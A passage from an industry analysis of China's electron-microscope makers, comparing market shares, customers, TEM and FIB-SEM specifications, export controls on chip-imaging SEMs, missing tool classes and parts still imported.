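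### What the shares of 22% and 7% measure

CIQTEK's reported market shares look much higher. In July 2026, 中财网 put the company's share at 22% for SEMs and 7% for FIB-SEMs, and ranked it first among Chinese brands in both. It is unclear whether these are shares of all sales or only of sales by Chinese brands, and whether they are based on units or revenue. The November article is even less clear, because its Chinese phrasing could easily mean that CIQTEK has 22% of sales by Chinese brands.

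CIQTEK's 7% share of FIB-SEM sales must be a share of a market that includes foreign brands. If it counted only Chinese brands and CIQTEK were still the leader, the other 93% would have to be split among at least fourteen Chinese companies with smaller shares, and far fewer than that sell FIB-SEMs.

The 22% figure for CIQTEK's SEMs probably covers foreign brands too. If the 70% estimate for the foreign share is right, Chinese brands accounted for roughly 160 of the 534 SEMs in the 2025 tenders. If CIQTEK had sold only 22% of those, or about 35 machines, it would have had to charge several million yuan more than the average tender price for each one to earn what it did, even though Chinese firms are strongest in cheaper models.

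The 22% is also unlikely to be a share of market revenue. Guanyan put the SEM market at 2.01 billion yuan in 2024, and 22% of that is 442 million. CIQTEK's microscope revenue in 2025 was about 421 million yuan including tax, and that also covers FIB-SEMs and exports.

The percentages make more sense as shares of the number of machines sold. Twenty-two per cent of the 534 SEMs is 117. The market figures suggest that China buys between 80 and 320 FIB-SEMs a year, so 7% would be between 6 and 22. Subtracting exports and FIB-SEMs, at 7 million yuan each, from CIQTEK's revenue leaves an average of 2 million to 3 million yuan per SEM, compared with 3.37 million in the tenders. CIQTEK's 22% is therefore most likely its share of the number of SEMs sold in China, perhaps counting only public tenders.

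The August summary repeats the estimate that foreign brands hold 70% of the SEM market, although that estimate may come from the same source as the figure in Huiran's promotional article. If foreign brands have 70% and CIQTEK has 22%, then KYKY, Huiran, Yidon and all the other Chinese makers share the remaining 8%, or about 43 machines in the 2025 tenders. CIQTEK would then have made nearly three-quarters of the Chinese-made SEMs, and its growth would account for a large part of the rise in the Chinese share since 2018.

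### Who buys from CIQTEK

Most of the customers CIQTEK describes are laboratories. It told investors that it had supplied more than 80 universities from the government's two lists of leading institutions, and more than 150 research institutes. These totals cover all its products, so some of these customers may have a quantum instrument but no microscope. Its other customers are corporate research laboratories and factory quality-control departments. 中财网 names two corporate customers, the carmaker BYD and the battery maker CATL.

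Neither is mainly a chipmaker. When the investors asked about demand for FIB-SEMs from the semiconductor industry, CIQTEK said chip companies need them to find the causes of faults, prepare cross-sections and raise yields. It said it was still testing its products with customers and developing the market. It declined to give customers' names, order numbers, prices or delivery plans. A supplier with large orders from a leading chip factory would have had a good reason to disclose at least the total, although companies often keep such details confidential and chip factories may insist on it.

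The strategic investors in CIQTEK's share sale include Giga Force (季丰电子), a Shanghai firm that tests chips and analyses their faults for other companies, and a fund belonging to BOE, a large maker of display panels, according to CIQTEK's notice of the results. Strategic investors of this type are supposed to have a business partnership with the company or want a long-term one, so Giga Force may use CIQTEK's microscopes or plan to. This is only a small clue, however, and Giga Force invested only 2.8 million yuan, less than the average price of one SEM in the 2025 tenders.

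### Bozhong Instrument's first two contracts

Bozhong Instrument is at a much earlier stage. Bozhong Precision set it up in March 2020, and until 2024 the new company paid for part of its TEM research with factory-automation work. It finished a prototype in 2022 and a second version in 2024, and launched the commercial model, the BZ-F200, in June 2025.

This had produced little business. Bozhong Precision told the exchange that Bozhong Instrument had revenue of 0.58 million yuan in 2024 and lost 15.5 million. In the first nine months of 2025, revenue was 1.84 million and the company lost another 14.8 million. By the end of September, its debts exceeded its assets by 9.6 million yuan.

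In January 2026 the company had two signed contracts for TEMs, worth about 12 million yuan together. One was with a technology company in Henan and the other with an agent in Beijing, which may have been buying for somebody else. It also had orders worth about 1.65 million yuan from research institutes for power supplies, electron guns and lenses. The reply describes customers including chip companies, universities and testing firms in several parts of China and abroad, but its list of orders includes no university or foreign buyer.

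If each contract is for one microscope, the average price is about 6 million yuan, compared with the usual 10 million for a 200-kilovolt TEM. The managers said they were charging less to win their first customers. A buyer paying 40% less may overlook faults that would matter at full price, so these early sales are weak evidence that the BZ-F200 can compete with an imported microscope.

The company can make 10 TEMs a year and planned to double that by rebuilding its factory in 2026 and 2027. China buys 187 to 300 TEMs a year, so 10 would meet 3% to 5% of demand. But the company did not expect to need all of its capacity soon. It forecast 40 million yuan from TEMs in 2026, which is four machines at the usual price or about seven at the introductory one. The two signed contracts cover less than a third of that. The company forecast 153 million yuan for 2030, or roughly 15 machines.

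There is reason to be cautious about the forecast. The valuers used it to value the company at 356 million yuan, and Bozhong Precision expected to record a gain of 123 million yuan when it gave up control. A lower forecast would have reduced the valuation and the gain, and the exchange asked Bozhong Precision to justify them. An accounting firm reviewed the change of control, but the technical comparisons and sales plans are the company's own. The valuers did visit the factory and confirmed that it had begun trial production in small batches in 2025.

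Funding is likely to be the main obstacle. Bozhong Precision estimated that the business would need several hundred million yuan over three to five years before it could break even. The new controlling investor, Tang Aiquan, already ran the company and agreed to invest 30.9 million yuan through two partnerships. The company was also talking to professional investors in January 2026, but none had signed a binding agreement.

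### TEM launches and deliveries

In January 2026, Bozhong Precision described Bozhong Instrument as the only Chinese company selling a 200-kilovolt TEM. On October 18, CIQTEK, a much richer company, launched a competing microscope, the TEM-F200, at the national electron microscopy conference in Nanjing.

The headline of 吴's article in Science and Technology Daily says that a Chinese 200-kilovolt TEM has achieved volume delivery, but the article reports only that the TEM-F200 is ready for it. 证券时报's *国仪公司发布200kV透射电镜 信息分辨率达0.1纳米*, published the same day, also says only that the microscope is ready for volume delivery, and recommends it for finding faults in chips. Neither article names a buyer or gives a price. The list of main products that CIQTEK gave investors a month earlier includes no TEM, so the company was probably not yet delivering them in quantity.

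Bioland Laboratory has launched two TEMs, the TH-F120 and the newer TH-F120C, which can keep samples frozen. In January 2026 Bozhong Precision compared its subsidiary's microscope with a 120-kilovolt model from an unnamed Chinese competitor, almost certainly the TH-F120, and listed that model as released. The TH-F120C was launched in November 2026, and Ma's report describes sample images shown at the launch. The developers want ordinary laboratories to be able to afford it, but Ma mentions no price or customer.

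| TEM | Maker | Launch | Best evidence of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH-F120 | Bioland Laboratory | January 2024 | A competitor listed it as released |
| BZ-F200 | Bozhong Instrument | June 2025 | Two signed TEM contracts; first machine shipped in December 2025 |
| TEM-F200 | CIQTEK | October 2026 | The company says it is ready for volume delivery |
| TH-F120C | Bioland Laboratory | November 2026 | Sample images at the launch |

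Shipping a microscope does not complete the sale. Bozhong Instrument shipped its first BZ-F200 on December 14, 2025, but its accounts for the year were expected to show no revenue from TEMs, probably because the customer still had to install and test the microscope. Henan Polytechnic University's contract likewise ties the last payment to final tests.

Bioland is a research institute, so it also needs a manufacturer. Its partner is the listed company in the China Iron and Steel Research Institute Group. Ma doesn't name the company, but it is probably NCS Testing Technology (钢研纳克), which makes instruments for analysing metals. If so, Bioland's partner already has a sales force, while Bozhong Instrument is still trying to build one.

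China has gone from one maker of commercial 200-kilovolt TEMs to two within a year, but only two purchase contracts are on record. Bozhong Precision acknowledged that Chinese TEMs mostly serve the low end and middle of the research market and entry-level industrial users, and that its subsidiary had yet to win the trust of leading chip companies. A state institute that needs a good TEM next year would still do better to find an imported one.

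### CD-SEMs for production lines

The market for CD-SEMs is largely separate from the market for laboratory SEMs. A chip factory buys a CD-SEM to measure thousands of wafers automatically, and cares most about speed and consistent results. A laboratory SEM has to accept samples of all shapes and materials, and its operator can spend an hour on one sample. A company that makes one type well may therefore have no product of the other type.

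China's main suppliers of electron-beam tools for production lines are different companies from those that sell to universities. Dongfang Jingyuan, in Beijing, makes CD-SEMs and machines that search wafers for defects. Jingce Electronics (精测电子), a listed company in Wuhan, began with equipment for testing display panels and has moved into inspection tools for chip factories.

These companies can spend far more on development than the TEM makers can. Bozhong Instrument's valuers used Jingce as one of their comparison companies and put its research spending at an annual rate of about 694 million yuan. Bozhong Instrument's was 18 million. Jingce spends most of that money on products other than electron microscopes, but even a small part of it would exceed Bozhong Instrument's entire research budget.

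Progress in CD-SEMs would help Chinese factories keep their production lines running if Hitachi stopped supplying them. It could also indirectly help the makers of laboratory microscopes, because the two kinds of machine share some technology, including electron guns and precise stages. Engineers who learn to build one could later help build the other.

CIQTEK's HEM6000 is a high-speed laboratory SEM for imaging large areas. Its purpose is close to that of the chip-imaging SEMs that Japan and the United States have restricted since 2024. It is the most obvious Chinese candidate to replace them, provided that its stage and software are accurate enough to join the images together.

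### Ion-beam tools, circuit edit and nanoprobers

CIQTEK is the only one of these makers with a documented business in ion-beam tools for laboratories. It sells three FIB-SEMs, the DB500, DB550 and DB600, and USTC has used one of its machines daily since 2024. Bozhong Instrument sells no FIB-SEM of its own but offers power supplies and electron guns to companies that build them. Huiran and Bioland describe only electron microscopes without an ion beam.

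Sales of 6 to 22 FIB-SEMs a year would be far too few for China's chip industry but plenty for a state laboratory. Whether the best Chinese model is precise enough matters much more to such a laboratory than the size of the domestic industry.

None of these companies lists a dedicated circuit-edit machine. CIQTEK's DB550 has the basic equipment, but circuit edit also requires software that aligns the ion beam with the chip's design drawings, and a choice of gases that remove one material without damaging the next. CIQTEK advertises its FIB-SEMs for cross-sections, fault-finding and making very small structures. A skilled operator could probably use one to change the wiring of an old chip with large features, but would be much more likely to destroy a recent chip.

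None of them lists a nanoprober either. The nearest product is a CIQTEK microscope that scans a tiny diamond sensor across a surface to map very weak magnetic fields. Electric currents produce such fields, so the microscope could help an engineer see where current is flowing in a circuit. The company told investors that it was testing its diamond sensors on chips, among other things. But the sensor doesn't touch the transistor and can't apply a voltage to it, so it can't replace the needles of a nanoprober.

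Both gaps probably exist for commercial reasons, since few laboratories need a circuit-edit machine or a nanoprober and CIQTEK can still earn more by taking SEM customers from foreign suppliers. If exports to China were banned, the government might pay a company to develop these tools despite the small number of users. Until a company does so, Chinese laboratories that want to probe a single transistor will probably depend on imported nanoprobers and their own ability to maintain them.

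## Specifications and measurements: how far Chinese tools lag imports

According to data sheets, the best Chinese machines nearly match ordinary imports on the resolution figures that makers advertise most. They are further behind at low voltages and in automation, and several specialised types of tool have no Chinese version. Nearly all the numbers come from the makers, so small differences between data sheets mean little.

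TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, makes Nvidia's current Blackwell AI chips with a version of its 5-nanometre process. The transistor gates in this process repeat about every 50 nanometres. The fins of the transistors and the narrowest wires repeat roughly every 30 nanometres, so a single narrow wire is about 15 nanometres wide.

### 200-kilovolt TEMs

Bozhong Precision compared the BZ-F200 with Thermo Fisher's Talos F200i in its reply to the stock exchange. Both have a point resolution of 0.25 nanometres, but the Talos has a better lattice resolution, 0.10 nanometres against the BZ-F200's 0.14. CIQTEK's newer TEM-F200 also has a point resolution of 0.25 nanometres, and 吴 gives its information resolution as 0.1 nanometres. The table also includes two more imports, the Talos F200X and the JEOL JEM-F200. The Talos F200X figures come from *High-resolution Transmission Electron Microscope*,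 a page by HKUST(GZ), a university in Guangzhou, about its own machine. The JEOL figures come from a Labcritics product listing, *JEM-F200 Multipurpose Analytical S/TEM*.

| 200-kilovolt TEM | Point resolution (nm) | Lattice resolution (nm) | Information resolution (nm) | Resolution in scanning mode (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bozhong BZ-F200 | 0.25 | 0.14 | not given | not given |
| CIQTEK TEM-F200 | 0.25 | not given | 0.10 | not given |
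| Thermo Fisher Talos F200i | 0.25 | 0.10 | not given | not given |
| Thermo Fisher Talos F200X | 0.25 | not given | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| JEOL JEM-F200 | 0.19–0.23 | 0.10 | 0.12 or better | 0.14–0.16 |

The resolution of the Talos F200X is 0.25, 0.16 or 0.12 nanometres, depending on the measure. CIQTEK's figure of 0.10 nanometres is information resolution and Bozhong's 0.14 is lattice resolution, so the two figures don't establish that CIQTEK's microscope is sharper.

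Point resolution depends mainly on the voltage and the main lens. The usual approximation is:

point resolution ≈ 0.66 × C^(1/4) × λ^(3/4)

Here C is the lens's spherical aberration, which measures how badly it focuses the outer part of the beam, and λ is the wavelength of the electrons. At 200 kilovolts the wavelength is 0.0025 nanometres, so a typical lens with a C of 1.2 millimetres gives 0.245 nanometres. Any competent maker using such a lens will report about 0.25 nanometres, so Bozhong's matching Thermo Fisher's figure shows little more than that its lens design is sound.

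Information resolution is a better test of the rest of the microscope because it depends on how little the electrons vary in energy, and so on the gun and the power supplies. Bozhong says its high-voltage supply is stable to one part per million, or 0.2 volts out of 200,000. The gun probably adds more blur than that. For one sample, Thermo Fisher's *Talos F200i (S)TEM* reports an energy resolution of 0.7 electronvolts with the standard gun and better than 0.26 with a cold field-emission gun, which works without heating the tip. Thermo Fisher and JEOL both offer cold guns, while the BZ-F200 has a heated one.

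Bozhong's gun is also dimmer, with a brightness of 1 billion amperes per square centimetre per steradian. Thermo Fisher's *Talos F200X G2 (S)TEM* lists 1.8 billion for the company's standard gun and 2.4 billion for its cold one. Mapping the chemical elements in a transistor takes a longer exposure with a dimmer gun, which gives the sample more time to drift.

CIQTEK's figure of 0.10 nanometres is the most impressive Chinese one in the table and would slightly beat the 0.12 listed for the Talos F200X. But the company announced it only in October 2026, and no outside laboratory appears to have published a test. Some of Bozhong's claims need more caution. In its reply, the company gives the BZ-F200's resolution as 0.23 nanometres in one table and 0.25 in another. It also describes the microscope as far ahead of Chinese rivals because a CIQTEK SEM resolves only 0.6 nanometres, but that comparison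 is meaningless because an SEM is a different kind of instrument.

Either Chinese TEM should be sharp enough for most work on AI chips. The most widely spaced planes of atoms in silicon are 0.31 nanometres apart, and the insulating layers in a gate are a few nanometres thick. With a good slice from the right place, an engineer could probably have used a BZ-F200 to find the abnormal gate material in the GlobalFoundries case.

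Bioland's 120-kilovolt microscopes are less suitable, because their slower electrons don't penetrate dense material as well. Ma gives the TH-F120C's information resolution as 0.23 nanometres. Bozhong's table appears to give 0.3 nanometres for the older TH-F120. But a brochure from CIQTEK, which was marketing that microscope by July 2024, shows crystal detail at 0.198 nanometres. The two figures probably refer to different measures of resolution.

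### SEMs

| Instrument | Resolution at 15 kV (nm) | Resolution at 1 kV (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| CIQTEK SEM5000Pro | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| CIQTEK SEM5000X | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Thermo Fisher Apreo, first generation | not given | 1.0 |
| Electron microscope in Thermo Fisher's Helios 6 HD | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Minimum in a Fuzhou University tender | 0.6 | 0.7 |

CIQTEK's SEM5000X matches the best import in the table at 15 kilovolts, and CIQTEK (2026) still advertises the model with the same figures. At 1 kilovolt, the smallest detail it can resolve is about 40% larger than for the electron microscope in the Helios, according to Thermo Fisher's *Helios 6 HD FIB-SEM* (2023). It equals the first version of Thermo Fisher's popular Apreo, which *Apreo SEM* lists at 1.0 nanometre without extra slowing of the beam. Thermo Fisher has since brought out the Apreo 2.

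Low-voltage resolution matters for chips because faster electrons penetrate deeper. At 15 kilovolts, electrons travel more than a micrometre into silicon, so the image mixes the surface with the layers beneath. At 1 kilovolt, they stop within a few tens of nanometres, and the engineer sees mostly the top layer. Even a resolution of 1.0 nanometre is small compared with a 15-nanometre wire, so CIQTEK's disadvantage would rarely stop an engineer from tracing a circuit, though the engineer could miss a thin residue or a slightly rough gate edge.

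CIQTEK can also lose sales because of this lag. Fuzhou University's *超高分辨冷场发射扫描电镜主要技术参数和服务要求* requires an SEM with a cold field-emission gun and a resolution of 0.7 nanometres at 1 kilovolt. The SEM5000X meets neither requirement, as it has a heated gun and a resolution of 1.0 nanometre at that voltage. The university may not have needed those features, since buyers can write requirements around an import they already prefer. CIQTEK may have narrowed the gap since then. Peking University's *CIQTEK*, a page for an October 2026 conference, lists a newer model, the SEM5000Ultra, among the company's high-end products.

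### The high-speed SEM and the export controls

The version of the high-speed HEM6000 in CIQTEK's 2024 brochure falls well short of the thresholds in the Japanese and US controls on chip-imaging SEMs. Its standard stage returns to the same position to within 600 nanometres in one direction and 300 in the other, while the controls' threshold is 30. CIQTEK's optional piezoelectric stage may be more precise. The microscope's images have about 67 million pixels, while the threshold is 200 million.

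The microscope's speed could make up for much of this. It can scan a pixel in as little as 10 nanoseconds. At that speed, photographing one layer of an 800-square-millimetre AI chip at 5 nanometres per pixel would take 32 trillion pixels and 3.7 days of scanning. The chip images in CIQTEK's brochure took 40 to 120 nanoseconds per pixel, a rate at which each layer would take 15 to 44 days. Moving the stage between images would add five or six days if each move took a second. An ordinary SEM would need nearly two and a half years to photograph the same layer.

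Stage errors would make the images harder to join, but not impossible. Each image would be about 41 micrometres wide, so an error of 0.6 micrometres is only 1.5% of its width. Software could correct it by matching the overlapping edges, at least where the pattern is distinctive. In a block of memory, where the same small cell repeats thousands of times, the software could easily misalign the images by a whole cell. Imaging the narrowest wires would also require smaller pixels, and halving the pixel width would quadruple the scanning time. Still, a laboratory with enough time could probably map the larger wires of a chip with this machine, so the export controls on imaging SEMs may delay such a project more than prevent it.

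Production-line SEMs seem to be further behind. *Китай создал «маленький литограф» для 14-нм чипов* (Jin, 2026), a Russian technology news article, describes a CD-SEM for 14-nanometre chips from Huiran Microelectronics, apparently an affiliate of the SEM maker. Intel was mass-producing 14-nanometre chips in 2014, so foreign chipmakers had suitable measuring tools about twelve years before Huiran presented its own. Other Chinese CD-SEM makers may be ahead of Huiran.

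### FIB-SEMs

The table compares CIQTEK's DB550 with three imports that also use a gallium ion beam.

| | CIQTEK DB550 | Thermo Fisher Scios 2 | Zeiss Crossbeam 550 | Thermo Fisher Helios 6 HD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEM resolution at 1 kV | 1.6 nm | 1.4 nm | 1.6 nm | 1.2 nm where the beams cross |
| Ion-beam resolution at 30 kV | 3 nm, method not given | 3.0 nm, edge method | about 3 nm | 2.5 nm, edge method; 4.0 nm, statistical method |
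| Ion-beam current | 1 pA–65 nA | 1.5 pA–65 nA | 1 pA–100 nA | not given |
| Automated slice preparation | none listed | not given | recipe-based | AutoTEM 6 |

CIQTEK's *FIB-SEM Microscopy* gives the DB550's resolution figures, and the company's catalogue *FIB SEMDB550* gives its current range. NIMS's *Carl Zeiss CrossBeam 550 Laser* describes a Crossbeam at a Japanese research institute. ZEISS advertises an ion-beam resolution of less than 3 nanometres for the Crossbeam.

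Thermo Fisher's two figures for the Helios differ because they come from different measuring methods. With the "selective edge" method, the operator picks a sharp edge in the image and measures how blurred it is. The statistical method, which Thermo Fisher prefers, gives a figure 60% larger for the same beam. CIQTEK probably used the edge method for the DB550, because the machine's ion-beam figures would then almost exactly match those that Thermo Fisher gives for the Scios 2, a mid-range model. In that case, the DB550's beam is slightly worse than the Helios's. If CIQTEK used the statistical method, the DB550 is better than Thermo Fisher's specialist machine for chip laboratories, which would be surprising.

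The Scios 2's successor, the Scios 3, has the same SEM resolution at 1 kilovolt, according to Thermo Fisher's *Advanced features of the Scios 3 FIB-SEM*. Thermo Fisher's *Scios 3S FIB-SEM for semiconductors* says the semiconductor version also has automatic slice-preparation software. Even a mid-range import therefore now has a feature that CIQTEK does not list for its FIB-SEMs.

Ion-beam resolution is also a poor guide to how precisely a machine can cut. Makers measure it at 30 kilovolts and a very low current, but raising the current to cut faster makes the beam much wider. The low voltage used for the final polish of a TEM slice, to avoid damaging the crystal, also widens the beam. At 500 volts, the Helios's ion beam resolves only 500 nanometres. CIQTEK's machines also go down to 500 volts, but the company gives no resolution at that setting.

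CIQTEK's best evidence of cutting quality is a test on a real 5-nanometre chip. CIQTEK cut a slice with the DB550, starting with a strong beam to remove material quickly and finishing with a low-voltage polish, then examined it in a TEM. The company reports intact fins, clear layers and no detectable damage to the silicon crystal. If this is accurate, the DB550 can prepare slices from the same generation of chips as Nvidia's Blackwell. But the company doesn't say how thick the slice was, how many attempts failed, or whether the operator was aiming at a particular transistor. The target matters because cutting through one faulty fin among billions is much harder than cutting one good slice from a regular array of fins.

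Thermo Fisher publishes more about the repeatability of its best system. Its *Helios 6 HX FIB-SEM* describes automatic preparation of slices less than 20 nanometres thick, placed to within a nanometre. Attaching the slice to its holder succeeds more than 95% of the time, and thinning it more than 90%. If these failures are independent, up to about one slice in seven could fail. Thermo Fisher also limits the claim to "a selected group of devices". Even so, a factory can plan around a known failure rate, and CIQTEK hasn't published one.

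A state laboratory that can work slowly has less need for automation. But it may have only a few samples of a controlled chip, so each failed cut would be a greater loss than in a factory.

### What data sheets leave out

Makers seldom publish how well a machine performs over a long working day. In its brochure, CIQTEK claims that the ion beam of the DB500, the DB550's sister model, can run for 72 hours without interruption and that the ion source lasts at least 1,000 hours. Both figures are normal for the industry, and Fujian University of Technology's FIB-SEM specification, *聚焦离子束双束扫描电镜（FIB）技术参数*, requires the same. But neither figure shows how far the beam drifts, and a drift of 10 nanometres would be enough to miss a fin.

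TEM makers publish stability figures for their power supplies, but not over the same time period. Henan provincial government (2023) published a tender for a 300-kilovolt TEM whose voltage varied by no more than 0.4 parts per million in a minute, measured from peak to peak. Global Times gives the TH-F120C's voltage stability as 2 parts per million per hour. Bozhong's figure of one part per million has no time period. Dividing an hourly drift by 60 can give a tiny figure per minute even if the voltage jumps around from second to second, so these numbers can't be used to rank the microscopes. No single figure measures how stably the power supply, gun, lenses, detectors and software work together, which CIQTEK's chairman, He Yu, told 吴 was the hard part of building a 200-kilovolt TEM.

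Neither Chinese nor foreign data sheets list uptime, the share of time a machine is fit for use. Thermo Fisher sells contracts with uptime targets, and has remote diagnostics and about 1,000 service staff worldwide. CIQTEK offers technical support within 24 hours and a three-year warranty on the DB500.

Chinese laboratories are making progress on software. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Dalian Scientists Develop World's First AI-driven Microscope* (2026) describes a TEM system, announced by the Dalian Institute of Chemical Physics in May 2026, that moves samples, takes images and analyses them without an operator. Materials at Extremes' *When electron microscopes think for themselves* (2026) reports the team's figures of 200 samples and 5,000 images a day, and adds that outside scientists still need to check them. That is about eight samples an hour, within the range of five to ten that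 Kirby and Gu give for a TEM in chip failure analysis. But the Dalian figures may not apply to chips, because the system measures particles, which are scattered over the sample and often look alike, while software for chips has to find one particular transistor.

### Evidence from outside the companies

Chinese tools have had few independent tests. CIQTEK reports that a DB550 is running at GSEM, a microscopy centre in South Korea. The sale is encouraging, because a Korean buyer can choose among all the imported brands and has no Chinese purchasing rules to follow. But CIQTEK's account, like the praise from USTC's staff, includes no measurements. Users tried out some of the BZ-F200's main parts before Bozhong launched it, according to Science and Technology Daily's *打破技术封锁!国产高端仪器取得重大进展* (2025), but the newspaper got this from the company.

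No survey of Chinese microscope users appears to compare domestic and imported machines. The general view is still that imports are better at the high end. *AI, science and the risks in China's reliance on imported precision equipment* (Chen, 2026) reports a researcher's warning that dependence on foreign high-end instruments is holding back China's use of AI in science. The warning covers scientific instruments as a whole, so it is only weak evidence about any particular CIQTEK model.

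A fair test would not cost much. A laboratory could give equally skilled operators a DB550 and a Helios, ask each to cut twenty slices through specified transistors on the same type of chip, and have someone judge the TEM images without knowing which machine cut the slices. Published research could also help, because scientists usually name the microscope they used. Studies of faults in recent chips would be far stronger evidence than studies of battery powders, which a much less precise machine can prepare.

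### Missing product classes

Some imported tools have no Chinese equivalent on the market at all.

| Type of tool | Imported example | Use in chip work | Nearest Chinese product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300-kilovolt TEM with aberration correction | JEOL JEM-ARM300F2 | Separating neighbouring columns of atoms | Bozhong's 200-kilovolt TEM; a 300-kilovolt model is in development |
| Plasma FIB | Thermo Fisher Helios 5 PXL | Cutting away large volumes quickly | CIQTEK DB550 |
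| Circuit-edit machine | Thermo Fisher Centrios HX | Rewiring a finished chip | CIQTEK DB550 |
| Nanoprober | Thermo Fisher nProber IV | Measuring single transistors | None |

Chinese universities already have some of the best imported TEMs. Wuhan University's *Trial operation of 300kV spherical aberration corrected transmission electron microscope* (2025) reports that the university opened a JEM-ARM300F2 with a resolution of 0.05 nanometres for trial use in November 2025. Bozhong's planned corrected TEM would reach 0.07 nanometres, but Bozhong gives no voltage for it. If it runs at 200 kilovolts, the gap is small, since the Henan tender specified 0.063 nanometres at that voltage in scanning mode. In January 2026 Bozhong's microscope was still only a plan, and the company admitted that it was a technological generation behind Thermo Fisher and JEOL in areas such as imaging single atoms.

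A tamperer would rarely need to see single atoms. Lacking a plasma FIB would be a bigger inconvenience. Thermo Fisher lists a maximum current of 2.6 microamperes for its Helios 5 PXL plasma FIB, 40 times the DB550's. If cutting speed rises in proportion to current, a cut that takes ten hours on the DB550 would take 15 minutes. The extra speed helps when the target lies under a thick layer of silicon or inside a stack of chips. A laboratory without a plasma FIB could grind or etch away most of the material first, but that would be more likely to damage the chip.

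The lack of a circuit-edit machine is a bigger obstacle. Even with a 3-nanometre beam, an operator editing a 15-nanometre wire has to reach it without cutting the wires above it, stop at the right depth and deposit a new connection that doesn't touch its neighbours. The DB500 has a single gas injector, while the Helios 5 PXL has room for up to six gases. Thermo Fisher Scientific built its first Centrios on the same platform as its Helios FIB-SEMs, so CIQTEK could plausibly develop a circuit-edit machine from the DB550.

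A nanoprober would require more new engineering. A Chinese company could start with a good SEM, but it would have to add several needles that hold their positions to within a few nanometres while an engineer takes electrical measurements. The nProber IV can also test transistors at temperatures from −40 to 150°C, which helps engineers find faults that appear only when a chip is hot or cold.

### The lag in years

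Few of these comparisons can be converted into a lag in years, because most data sheets don't give a launch date and some tools have no Chinese version.

| Tool | Basis for the estimate | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| SEM at 15 kV | SEM5000X equals the Helios 6 HD's electron microscope | None on paper |
| SEM at 1 kV | SEM5000X equals the first Apreo | About one product generation |
| FIB-SEM, manual work | DB550 is close to the Scios 2 | About one generation behind mid-range imports |
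| FIB-SEM, automated slices | Thermo Fisher's data sheet dates from October 2023 | At least three years |
| 200-kilovolt TEM | Similar resolution, dimmer gun in Bozhong's case | Small on paper, unknown in daily use |
| Corrected 300-kilovolt TEM | Henan sought one in November 2023 | At least three years |
| CD-SEM | Huiran's 14-nanometre model | About twelve years, perhaps less for other makers |
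| Plasma FIB, circuit edit, nanoprober | No Chinese product to compare | Cannot be dated |

The two lags estimated at "at least three years" may be longer, since the imports may be much older than the documents that describe them. The estimate for automated slices would be wrong if CIQTEK has added the feature without advertising it.

China could take more or less time to catch up than the current lag. Bozhong took about five years to develop the BZ-F200. A company that began work on an aberration-corrected 300-kilovolt TEM in 2026 and took as long would launch it in about 2031. CIQTEK has far more money than Bozhong's former subsidiary and might be faster, but aberration correctors are difficult to build, and a first model usually needs several more years of use before laboratories trust it.

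## Supplier lists and parts: what is still foreign inside Chinese machines

A foreign government could try to slow China's microscope makers by restricting a few parts instead of whole microscopes. How well that would work depends on what the makers still buy abroad, and they disclose little about it. Bozhong Precision's reply to the stock exchange lists the parts that Bozhong Instrument makes but does not name its suppliers. The valuers expected material costs to fall as the company chose better suppliers and brought outsourced work in-house, so it must buy from other firms, though these could all be Chinese.

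A company that goes public in Shanghai, as CIQTEK did, normally has to name its five largest suppliers in its prospectus. These lists rank suppliers by money spent, so they are likely to miss a cheap part that the machine can't work without. They may also name a distributor instead of the manufacturer.

Even instrument makers may not fully know who makes which parts in China. In May 2026 the China Instrument and Control Society was asking parts suppliers to register on a form that sorts parts into sources, detectors, and equipment that moves the sample or creates the vacuum.

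The table lists well-known foreign suppliers of each part, but they may not sell to Chinese microscope makers. Bozhong rates its electron source and 200-kilovolt supply as highly difficult. The other difficulty ratings are rough judgements.

| Part | Well-known foreign suppliers | Chinese supply | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron source | Denka, Thermo Fisher | Bozhong sells one | High |
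| Ion source | Thermo Fisher, Orsay Physics | Unclear | High |
| High-voltage supply | Spellman, Matsusada | Bozhong sells several | High at 200 kilovolts |
| Lenses | Mostly the microscope makers | Bozhong sells them; Huiran makes its own | High |
| Stage | Microscope makers, SmarAct | Bozhong and Bioland have their own | Medium to high |
| Vacuum pumps | Pfeiffer, Edwards, Agilent | KYKY sells some types | Medium |
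| Detectors and cameras | Hamamatsu, Gatan | Bioland has its own TEM camera | Medium for SEMs, high for TEMs |
| X-ray analyser | Oxford Instruments, Bruker, EDAX | Unclear | High |
| Control electronics | AMD, Analog Devices (chips) | Chinese circuit boards; origin of the chips unclear | Medium for boards, high for chips |
| Software | Mostly the microscope makers | Makers write their own | Medium |

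### Sources, power supplies and lenses

The electron source in most high-resolution microscopes is an emitter, a tungsten needle coated with zirconium oxide and heated to about 1,500°C. The emitter is a small part of the electron gun, and a company can buy it and build the rest of the gun itself. A maker that claims to have developed its own gun may still import the emitter.

Bozhong sells electron sources and says they emit 200 to 500 microamperes per steradian (a measure of how much current goes into a given cone), which is normal for this type. It does not say how long they last, which a laboratory needs to know to plan replacements.

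The company also claims to be the only Chinese supplier of electron guns, electron sources and ultra-stable power supplies. Its own comparison contradicts this, listing a Chinese competitor's 120-kilovolt gun and power supply as already released. The claim may have been true of 200-kilovolt parts in January 2026, but even then Bozhong listed its 200-kilovolt gun as for its own use.

Power supplies are difficult to make because they must be very steady. Bozhong says the competitor's supply varies by 10 parts per million, or 1.2 volts out of 120,000. That is more than the 0.7-electronvolt energy spread of Thermo Fisher's standard gun, so the supply could blur the image more than a good gun would. Bozhong's figure for its own supply is one part per million, which avoids this problem.

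A magnetic lens is a coil inside a carefully machined iron shell, and it needs a steady current as well. The blur in focus is at most roughly:

focus blur ≈ C × (ΔV/V + 2ΔI/I)

Here C is the lens's chromatic aberration, typically a millimetre or so, V is the accelerating voltage and I is the current in the lens. Variation in the current counts twice because the strength of the lens depends on the square of the current. If C is 1.2 millimetres and both supplies vary by one part per million, the focus moves by up to 3.6 nanometres. A variation of ten parts per million in the lens current alone would move it by 24 nanometres. Bozhong rates its lens-current supply as at least as hard to make as its 200-kilovolt supply.

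Bioland's developers report a similar lens supply for the TH-F120C, stable to within one part per million over an hour. Global Times also says the microscope's high-voltage supply delivers up to 10 amperes. At 120 kilovolts that would be 1.2 megawatts, far more than a microscope needs, so the figure presumably belongs to the lens supply.

Bozhong's parts orders are the best evidence that Chinese substitutes are on sale. By January 2026 it had five, all from research institutes it doesn't name:

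| Location of the institute | Parts ordered |
|---|---|
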